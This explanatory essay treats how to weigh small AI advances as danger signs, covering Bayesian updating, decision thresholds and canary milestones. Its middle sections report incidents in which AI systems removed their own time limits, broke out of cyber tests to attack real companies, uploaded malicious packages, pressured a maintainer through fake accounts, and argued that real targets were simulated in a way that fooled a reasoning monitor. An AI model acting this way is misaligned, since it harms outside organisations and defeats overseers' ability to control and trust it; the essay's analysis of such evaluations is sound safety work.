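# Judging Whether Incremental AI Advances Signal Danger

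## What it means for a small advance to be a sign of danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves mostly in small steps. A new model might score a few points higher than its predecessor on a mathematics test, or work alone on a programming job for somewhat longer. Some people see such a model as one more useful product, while others take it as evidence that a system able to do great harm is closer than they had thought.

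The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks; malfunctions, including people losing control of an AI system altogether; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labor market. A small advance may add to one of these risks directly, as when a new model gives attackers a skill they lacked. Or the new model may do little harm itself but be a sign that a harmful successor is more likely than it seemed before. The two cases call for different responses. Withholding a model keeps it from attackers but does not delay a harmful successor, because the methods that produced the model still exist.

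### What people ask when they ask whether to worry

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). Whether that score is alarming depends first on whether it is genuine, since the model may have seen the answers during training or found a gap in the scoring rule. If the score is genuine, evaluators still have to work out what the model can do outside the test, because a test exercise may be much easier than breaking into a company whose security staff are watching. It also matters how fast the ability is growing, and a rise to 100% from the previous model's score suggests much slower growth if that score was 97% than if it was 10%. Researchers also measure growth by the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes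 with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Whether an advance will cause harm is a separate question. Skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues regard it as uncertain which side will gain more. Even expecting harm does not settle whether to release the model anyway, restrict it, ask for more tests, or stop training the next one. Some developers decide part of this in advance by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

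People who disagree about a new model are often answering different questions in this chain. An engineer who says the model's score is genuine and an economist who says the model will cause little damage can both be right.

### Capability, propensity and the frontier

A system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model that fails a test may still have the capability, so one clear success is usually stronger evidence than one failure.

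*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when left to choose, as distinct from what it is able to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that estimating how likely a capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. Propensity can fall as capability rises. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target it had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But a low rate may not hold under different conditions. Among the previous year's models, *PropensityBench* (2025) found some with a low propensity for risky behavior in standard tests, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2%, but rates of up to 59.3% when such models were under pressure.

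A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models appear, even if it has not changed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses this definition but also quotes another, which reserves the term for models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under the second definition, anyone who calls a model "frontier" has already judged it potentially dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

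In December 2026, the most capable public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for the hardest projects. Models of this class can operate a computer, write and test software, and solve research-level mathematics. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their abilities are uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including these two, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too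 unsafe*, reports that both companies also have models far more powerful than those they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Whether such systems amount to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a review that compared nine definitions. Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and Hong's result is evidence that today's public models don't meet that definition. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* requires only "a wide range" of such tasks, and a reader could argue that today's public models already meet that standard. A forecast of "AGI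 by 2028" means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

### How far one result should move a belief

Probability theory gives an exact way to say how much a small advance should count. Imagine an official who gives a 10% chance to a dangerous system arriving within three years, where "dangerous" has some agreed meaning, say a system that its own developers cannot shut down. A laboratory then publishes a new result. The official asks how probable that result would be if such a system were on its way, and how probable it would be if not, and divides one number by the other. The quotient is the *likelihood ratio*. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set out the rule for using it:

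odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the result is twice as likely when a dangerous system is coming as when one is not, the odds become 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%. The answer is the same whether those two likelihoods are 80% and 40% or 2% and 1%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa, who write about AI-generated findings in science, argue that the strength of evidence depends almost entirely on the lower number, the chance of seeing the result when the claim is false. They recall Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reading unconscious cues from the person asking. Its impressive answers were no evidence of arithmetic, because a horse that couldn't do arithmetic produced them just as reliably. An impressive demonstration by an AI company should be judged the same way.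 If the company could have staged it with or without a dangerous system in prospect, the ratio is close to 1 and the official should stay near 10%.

Suppose four more independent results follow, each with a ratio of 2. The official goes from 18% to 31%, then 47%, 64% and 78%. None of the five results was strong, but someone who dismissed each one as too weak to matter would still be at 10%. The essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* describes the same problem, that a single advance tends to look like a gimmick, but after many of them, dismissing each one looks like changing the standard.

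The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent once the outcome is given. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) states this condition for signals used to predict whether an AI agent will finish its task. Here it means that if the official already knew whether a dangerous system was coming, learning one result would not help in guessing the others. Real advances often fail this condition. For example, the five benchmark scores near the top of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement all belong to one model, so whatever made that model better probably raised several of them at once. Scores from rival companies are more independent, but not fully so if the companies rely on the same training methods.

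A rough correction is to treat five results with a correlation of ρ between them as 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent results, a formula that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to test prompts written from a common template. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1 results, and the official's estimate ends at 19%, barely above where a single result would have put it. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate ends at 26%. Kaur calls the method a heuristic, and nobody knows the true correlation between, say, a mathematics record and a hacking record. Still, the gap between 19% and the 78% reached by treating all five results as independent is wide enough that the first thing to ask about a run of alarming news is how many separate causes it has.

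Advances that everyone expected deserve less of a reaction. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who grow much more worried whenever a better model appears, although steady improvement was easy to predict. Suppose the official had been 95% sure that the result would come. Seeing it can then raise a 10% estimate of the probability of danger to about 10.5% at most, because a result that was almost certain overall must also have been almost certain if there were no danger.

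Carlsmith also argues that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Take the result that is 80% likely if a dangerous system is on the way and 40% likely if not. The official should expect to see it 44% of the time and to end at 18%. The other 56% of the time, the result fails to appear and the official should drop to just under 4%. The weighted average is 10%, the official's current estimate. A result's failure to appear is also evidence, though it makes no headlines. Carlsmith adds that a person can still expect to drift toward worry when each likely step would raise their estimate of the risk a little and an unlikely stall would lower it a lot.

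### False alarms and missed warnings

An official who uses such numbers to decide whether to act can raise a *false alarm*, by acting against a danger that isn't there, or make a *missed warning*, by doing nothing about a real one. For any given body of evidence, lowering the threshold for action leads to more false alarms and fewer missed warnings.

Raising a false alarm and missing a danger seldom do equal harm. A false alarm delays a useful service by some months and reduces the credibility of whoever raised it. Missing a danger may lead to deaths, and the harm may be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

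Kaur turns this difference into a rule. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is the better choice as long as the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. The same rule works for the official, with some expensive precaution in place of the delay. If L is 100, the threshold is a probability of about 1%, and the official should have taken the precaution before the new result came out. If L is 2, the threshold is 33%, and a result that raises the probability to 18% is not enough. The result changes the decision only when L is between 4.5 and 9, where 10% is below the threshold and 18% is above it. An advance can therefore be good evidence of danger without giving anyone a reason to act differently.

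The rule's main weakness is that people can only guess L. Someone who sets it at a million will stop everything over a one-in-a-million chance, and the delay does harm if the system would have helped to find a medicine. It helps to estimate L separately for each possible response. Another month of testing does much less harm than a halt, so L is far higher for testing given the same danger, and evidence too weak to justify a halt can easily justify more testing.

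People also tend toward missed warnings or false alarms without deciding to. Safety tests tend to miss warnings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations underestimate the worst cases. Part of the reason is that a test can easily miss rare harms. By Kaur's figures, a model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of showing no harm in a test of 520 prompts. In the other direction, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and overestimate its chance of recurring, compared with less conspicuous but more common risks.

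### How much time a warning leaves

A sign of danger can be correct and still come too late. Its *lead time*, the interval between the sign and the event it warns of, has to be longer than the response takes. If a law needs two years to pass and take effect, a sign six months ahead is too late for legislation, though a company could still respond by tightening access to its models.

Early signs tend to be ambiguous, and the evidence improves as the event gets closer. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A sign also does not show how far off the event is. The lead time becomes known only when the event happens, if it ever does.

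Secrecy gives people outside the companies less warning. If Anthropic and OpenAI already have models well beyond their public ones, as Mills reports, then outsiders who count from the release date overestimate how much time they have. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the dangerous event could happen before a release.

Judging whether a small advance is a sign of danger takes several steps, and people can make mistakes at any of them. They have to read the result correctly and compare it with milestones that were named as warnings before anyone reached them. They then need a measure of progress, such as the length of the tasks that AI completes or a general score of ability, that is good enough to distinguish steady growth from acceleration. It is harder to judge when a capability has become dangerous and whether stronger systems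 will on balance help or hurt. The last step is to act on the warning, which people do not always do even when they accept it.

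## Reading a single alarming result

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* discusses two AI systems that got around limits their makers had set. Both incidents sounded alarming until someone explained how they happened. The systems are now obsolete, but people offered much the same explanations in 2026, when far stronger models broke into real companies' computers. Only some of these explanations are good reasons to stop worrying.

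### Two systems that got around their limits

Sakana, a Japanese startup, worked with academic collaborators on what it called an AI scientist. Users gave the system a computer program, and it proposed improvements, tested them with a coding tool and wrote up the results as a scientific paper. Experts found the papers trivial and poorly reasoned. The system became known because, when it could not produce a good paper within the time limit the researchers had set, it edited its own code to remove the limit.

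Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had studied the case in depth, was not impressed. The coding tool worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. In this case the error was a timeout, so the model removed the time limit. It need not have wanted more time to do this. Its programmers had done nothing to stop it from changing its own code.

The other system was OpenAI's o1, nicknamed Strawberry. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested its hacking ability by asking it to break into a protected file and report the contents. The testers had set up the exercise wrongly, so the file was out of reach. o1 found a misconfigured part of the test computer that it should not have been able to access, and used it to start a new copy of the exercise that contained the file. Alexander's less alarming explanation is that OpenAI told a hacking AI to hack and forgot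 to add that its own machines were off limits. Those machines were also very easy to hack. In the same evaluation, o1 passed some high-school-level hacking challenges but no college-level ones.

OpenAI called the behavior "benign" and within the range of ordinary system administration, but also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money or computer access, because these help with almost any goal. OpenAI's two descriptions are compatible, since o1 did no harm but responded to an impossible task by acquiring access that nobody had meant it to have.

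### The tests of intelligence that people abandoned

Alexander places these cases in a longer history in which people name a test of real intelligence, a machine passes it, and people drop the test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine could think if it could pass for a human in conversation. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, already fooled some people, and by 2024 Alexander thought that language models either had passed the test or soon would, and that nobody would care. Chess was a test in the 1970s, but when Deep Blue beat the human champion in 1997, it did so by searching vast numbers of possible moves, which hardly seemed like thought. In the 2010s several AI scientists trusted Winograd schemas, ambiguous sentences in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. A GPT model solved them easily, and some of the scientists suspected that it had seen the answers in training.

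People also discounted AI's advances in art, poetry, proofs and scientific discovery. Image and text models seemed only to blend what humans had made. AlphaFold solved the hard problem of how proteins fold, but people called it "just mechanical". AlphaGeometry found new proofs, but only of a narrow kind that few mathematicians wanted.

Alexander offers three explanations for this history and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence may be easier than anyone expected, as ELIZA suggests. People may be too proud to credit a machine with intelligence. Or intelligence may always consist of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search and pattern matching, so that anyone who learns how a system works stops being impressed. Alexander leans toward this last view. If it is right, every result has a dull mechanism behind it, so finding one is no evidence that the result is unimportant. That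 would also explain why advances look like gimmicks when people consider them one at a time.

Alexander recalls that around 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to its users to achieve its goals, do things its makers neither programmed nor wanted, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done some version of all of these. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, had declared its love for a reporter and tried to break up the reporter's marriage, and people found it funny. Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everybody knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, and people leave the problem to cybersecurity staff.

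If people dismiss each alarming result for good reasons, they never reach a point where alarm should begin. Alexander does not say that they were wrong to dismiss these results. Nobody should have concluded from ELIZA that intelligence was a solved problem, or from a chatbot's invented references that it had turned evil.

Some commenters on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought the word "intelligence" was causing the trouble. One proposed arguing about effectiveness instead, such as how close a system is to improving itself. Another wrote that a toaster with nuclear launch codes is dangerous and an AI without an internet connection is not, so what people connect a system to matters more than the system itself. But this commenter made an exception for a system that can gain access nobody gave it. o1 had done that on a very small scale.

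### When an explanation removes the danger

Explaining a result away is correct when the explanation implies that the behavior would disappear in the situations people are worried about. Clever Hans, the horse, couldn't answer questions without the questioner's cues. Similarly, Deep Blue's victory gave no cause for alarm outside chess, because a machine that searches through chess moves can't do anything else.

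Koppel's explanation refutes the claim that Sakana's system wanted more resources. But a system that treats a time limit as an error to fix will probably do the same to any other limit that appears to it as an error and that it can edit, including one that protects something valuable. The episode was harmless because this limit protected only the researchers' time and because the system was weak, and neither has to be true of its successors.

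The same goes for o1. If the only explanation is that a hacking AI will hack whatever lies between it and its target, then a better hacker in another badly built test should get further. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called the incident a "warning shot", so Alexander's prediction that nothing would seem frightening was too strong.

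Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that models it was testing had acted against real people.

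The models' ability to do this was not very surprising. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect it. The incidents should therefore change estimates of capability only a little. They are more informative about the models' propensity to do such things and how well developers contain them.

### What the testers asked for and what they left open

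All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret text from a target machine. The testers had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards that released models have, which is normal for these tests. They told the models they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise, which left the internet reachable. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. UK AISI, in contrast, gave its agents internet access deliberately. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute wanted them to have the tools a real attacker would have.

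Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, see circumstances like these as the main issue. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argue that AI companies exaggerate their products' powers and that the claims shrink when independent experts check them. According to InternetUA's summary of the column (2026), the security experts they cite attributed the hacking stories to OpenAI's negligence and its failure to follow basic, established practice, not to models acting on their own. In the Turkish version published by Bianet (2026), Gebru and Bender also object to the term "rogue models" because they think it shifts agency from the companies to their products. They argue that this advertises the software as superhuman and helps the companies avoid answering for what they did.

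Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* complains that people discuss AI as if it were a force that no one designed. An opinion piece on Common Dreams observes that the companies made their disclosures while trying to attract investors, so a report of a rogue agent also served as publicity.

Much of this is right. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring the tests as they ran. A company's own dramatic story is also weak evidence because the company has a commercial motive for telling it, though AISI has no model to sell.

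Poor security explains how the models could reach real systems, but not what they did there. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simulated exercise that Anthropic ran on several of its models, again with a gap in the setup and no permitted way to succeed. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. All of them faced the same gap, so the difference has to come from the models. Gebru and Bender's point about accountability still holds, because the company that trained a model is responsible for its behavior as well as for the test.

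*The AI industry has taken a doomer turn* (2026), in MIT Technology Review, comes closer to the replay results. It attributes the hacking incidents to a defective, badly trained model rather than one that was too clever. This explanation is deflating, like Koppel's. It makes talk of a cunning machine look silly, but it does not reduce the danger, because a defect in a capable system can do a great deal of harm.

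### What the models had reason to believe

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behavior by the models, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning before acting that their surroundings were simulated, and an attack on a simulated company hurts nobody. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

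The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to enter one firm's database. Anthropic thinks all fifteen systems belonged to security firms that scan new packages for threats. To test whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on a real system, researchers showed fresh copies of it the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies identified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly identified about 1% that way during the incident. The model was able to recognize the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

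Researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record and changed what it saw. The results show how well its stated reasons explained its actions.

| What Anthropic changed in the replay | What Claude Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model settled on its plan | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as with no change |
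| Added a plain statement that the system was live and on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays |
| Reminded it of the limits of the task immediately before it acted | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Gave no reminder | Never stopped |

With the added signs of reality, the share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the attacks should have become rarer as that belief weakened, but they did not. But a plain statement did stop the original plan, so the model was not indifferent to real harm either. Anthropic calls the problem recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and suspects that the model's recent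 activity gave it a kind of momentum that an earlier instruction could not overcome.

Replays can also show that a reassuring result is unreliable. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outside systems but stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have gone on indefinitely. But when the same model's instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Some of the danger therefore came from giving it an exercise that it could not finish or leave.

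Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model was much less likely to proceed when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack. A reader who knew only that three Claude models had attacked real organizations would not know that this one mainly needed clearer instructions.

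Anthropic also found no sign in these incidents that the models pursued goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. The models were trying to complete the exercise, as o1 had been in 2024.

In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

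This fits Anthropic's replays, in which Mythos 5 continued even after noting that its target might be real. Only a plain statement stopped the upload in those replays, so a model's awareness of possible harm is a weak safeguard.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sound, because if evaluators always excused bad behavior when the model's reasoning called the situation a test, a model that was good at inventing reasons for that conclusion could never fail.

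### Whether it happens again, and whether newer models do it less

A single incident could be a fluke, and the number of attempts behind it helps show whether it was. AISI ran its challenge 122 times across several models, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. That rate, about 8%, is too high for a fluke, but a tester who ran the challenge only ten times with the same mix of models would have had a better than 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one model, Mythos 5. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models when they replayed the scenario, so the behavior was not limited to one product.

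Anthropic's far larger search scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as severe as the four it had disclosed. That is reassuring about past incidents, but it does not give a rate, because many of the transcripts came from settings unrelated to hacking. It is more useful to compare the incidents with other occasions when a model had both a reason to leave the exercise and a way to do it.

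The two models that did better in Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are newer than Mythos 5. This matters to anyone who reads the incidents as a sign of what is coming, because if the behavior grew with capability, each new model would do worse. Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement to better training. It found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding alignment training reduced such reasoning on a test not used in the training.

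XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. AISI points to the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because someone is probably checking, or badly because nothing in the test is real. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure could therefore be too low or too high as a guide to what these models would do to a real company.

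More replays of the same kind will not settle this, since every replay is a simulation. Records of real use would be better evidence if the developer's monitors detect problems. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviors reliably. But its new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

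## Milestones named in advance as warning signs

An alarming result is harder to explain away if someone said beforehand what it would mean. A *canary* is a milestone chosen in advance because reaching it would warn that a larger change is near. The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground, which reacted to carbon monoxide before people did. Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, argues that choosing a canary makes a view of the future falsifiable, because whoever chose it has to reconsider that view if the sign appears. Wood also planned to ask which signs should make people less worried. A list of alarming signs can reassure people only if its author says when the signs should have appeared by.

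### Etzioni's four canaries

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of "canaries", milestones that would serve as warning signs. Etzioni had been arguing for years with people who feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier exchange, in which Etzioni criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, then surveyed AI researchers to refute him. The canaries were an attempt to avoid relying on opinions. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni explained that if AI reached these milestones, it was much closer than people had thought. If it didn't, the danger was still hypothetical and decades or even centuries away.

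The warning sign Etzioni found most interesting was an AI system that formulates its own learning problems. In 2020, people decided what a machine should learn, collected and labeled the examples, and defined what counted as an error. The machine did only the last step, finding statistical patterns. Etzioni compared such machines to baby penguins, which eat fish their parents have caught and chewed. A teenager who wants to drive, by contrast, plans lessons, notices a bad angle when parking, and works on correcting it.

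The other three milestones were self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. Cars had to drive as well as people, so a limited service that only reduced accidents would not count. An AI doctor had to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, even in unexpected circumstances. A substantive conversation on a rich topic would meet the third milestone. When Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, Alexa couldn't answer.

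Etzioni left out victories at games such as Go, because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also left out the full Turing test, because he thought a machine able to pass it would already have reached human level, too late for the test to serve as a warning.

Etzioni wrote that once AI reached one of the canary milestones, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The argument for preparing earlier is that a catastrophe would be terrible enough to justify it, even if very unlikely. Etzioni thought this resembled Pascal's wager, which holds that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. That reasoning can also support the opposite action, since some other god might punish Christians.

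### Whether a fallen canary leaves enough time

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, reprinted Etzioni's article with objections in *Response to Oren Etzioni* (2020). He accepted much of it, agreeing that machines could not yet formulate their own learning problems or work as doctors, probably wouldn't within ten years, and would be close to human level when they could do either. But he objected that if human-level AI follows soon after these milestones, they leave little time to prepare, and preparation might take many years. He also thought it was naive to expect preparation to consist of off-switches and red lines.

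Kokotajlo argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, a government could refuse to fund disease control until a local outbreak was spreading rapidly, because an outbreak always comes before a pandemic. The outbreak would be a perfectly reliable canary, but the government would still start too late. On Pascal's wager, Kokotajlo replied that people buy fire insurance and wear seatbelts, and that human-level AI arriving soon was more likely than the house fires and car crashes they guard against.

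Etzioni's list was supposed to be less speculative than Bostrom's arguments, but Kokotajlo pointed out that Etzioni was also guessing which technologies would come first, with no historical data to go on. The most important guess is how long before human-level AI each milestone would be reached. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to human-level AI within five years. They think there is a 70% chance that a given milestone has already been reached if human-level AI is coming that soon, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Learning that the milestone hasn't been reached lowers their estimate to about 3.6%. To get down to about 0.1%, they would have to be 99% sure that the milestone comes at least five years before human-level AI. Etzioni gave no evidence for that much confidence, and it's hard to see what evidence could have supported it.

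In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason to think there will be time. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, and expect society to be able to prepare as the technology spreads. This is plausible for harms that depend on many people adopting AI, such as job losses. It is less reassuring about a danger that arises inside a laboratory, because that doesn't require anyone else to adopt AI first.

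### Choosing canaries with a graph

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) presents a method for choosing warning signs, or "canaries", without relying on one person's intuition. The method starts from a particular event, such as the arrival of human-level AI or the automation of half of all jobs.

The organizers first ask experts from many fields about the limits of current AI, and avoid questions outside each expert's competence. Machine learning researchers can describe the weaknesses of the methods they use, and psychologists can describe human abilities that machines lack, but neither group is trained to name the steps to human-level AI. The organizers then turn each limitation into a milestone, which is the ability AI would have without that limitation.

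Next, the experts draw a directed graph in which each node is a milestone. An arrow from one node to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The group argues about the arrows and votes if it can't agree. Finally, it looks for two kinds of node as candidates for canaries: those with unusually many outgoing arrows, since progress there could unlock many other abilities at once, and bottlenecks, which lie on the only path to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone give stochastic gradient descent, a way of training neural networks, as an example of a past advance that helped to unlock several others, including image recognition and translation.

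Suppose a group of experts agrees on five milestones that would come before an AI system develops a new chemical without a human chemist.

| Milestone | What it leads to | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Planning experiments; learning from failures; noticing faulty data | 3 |
| Planning experiments | Learning from failures; running equipment | 2 |
| Learning from failures | Running equipment | 1 |
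| Noticing faulty data | Running equipment | 1 |
| Running equipment | The new chemical | 1 |

Long-term memory has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the early warning sign. Running equipment is a bottleneck because every path to the new chemical goes through it, and it serves as a late warning sign.

If the experts got one arrow backward, and a system learns what is worth remembering only once it can plan, then planning has three outgoing arrows and memory has two, so the group has been watching the wrong ability. A missing arrow can be a worse mistake. If a system that plans well can send its instructions to a commercial laboratory, there should be an arrow from planning straight to the new chemical. Running equipment is then no longer a bottleneck, and anyone who waits for it as the canary may get no warning.

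Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on *high-level machine intelligence*, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and animal cognition. One question was what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. Their earlier *Canaries in Technology Mines* lists the 34 resulting milestones, from grammar and object permanence to conscious perception.

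No group of experts drew the graph. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves and called it far from definitive. They proposed three canaries:

- Representations that allow variable binding, which means attaching symbols to what a system has learned so that it can reuse them. They thought this underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognize when it applies and revise it. They expected it to unlock continual learning, and in the earlier version also analogical reasoning and action in environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.
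- Positing unobservables, which means using concepts such as number or intention that are not visible in a scene.

The earlier version, based on the same interviews, had only the first two, which suggests that much depends on who draws the graph. Cremer and Whittlestone also cite an earlier survey in which experts found many relationships between AI milestones plausible. The graph's arrows have no dates or weights, so they show the order of events but not the lead time.

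They also sketched a way to find warning signs of election manipulation. They would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One likely answer was that voters stop talking to a social media bot once they realize it isn't human. Language experts could then map the steps to a more convincing bot, and one of those steps, perhaps the ability to detect sentiment, would be the canary.

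### How the lists have fared

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's four canary milestones that AI reached, and AI was already making progress toward it when Etzioni named it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply noted that GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had raised the best score by a language model on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like the trophy question, from 63% to 71%. People scored about 92%. By early 2023, ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic.

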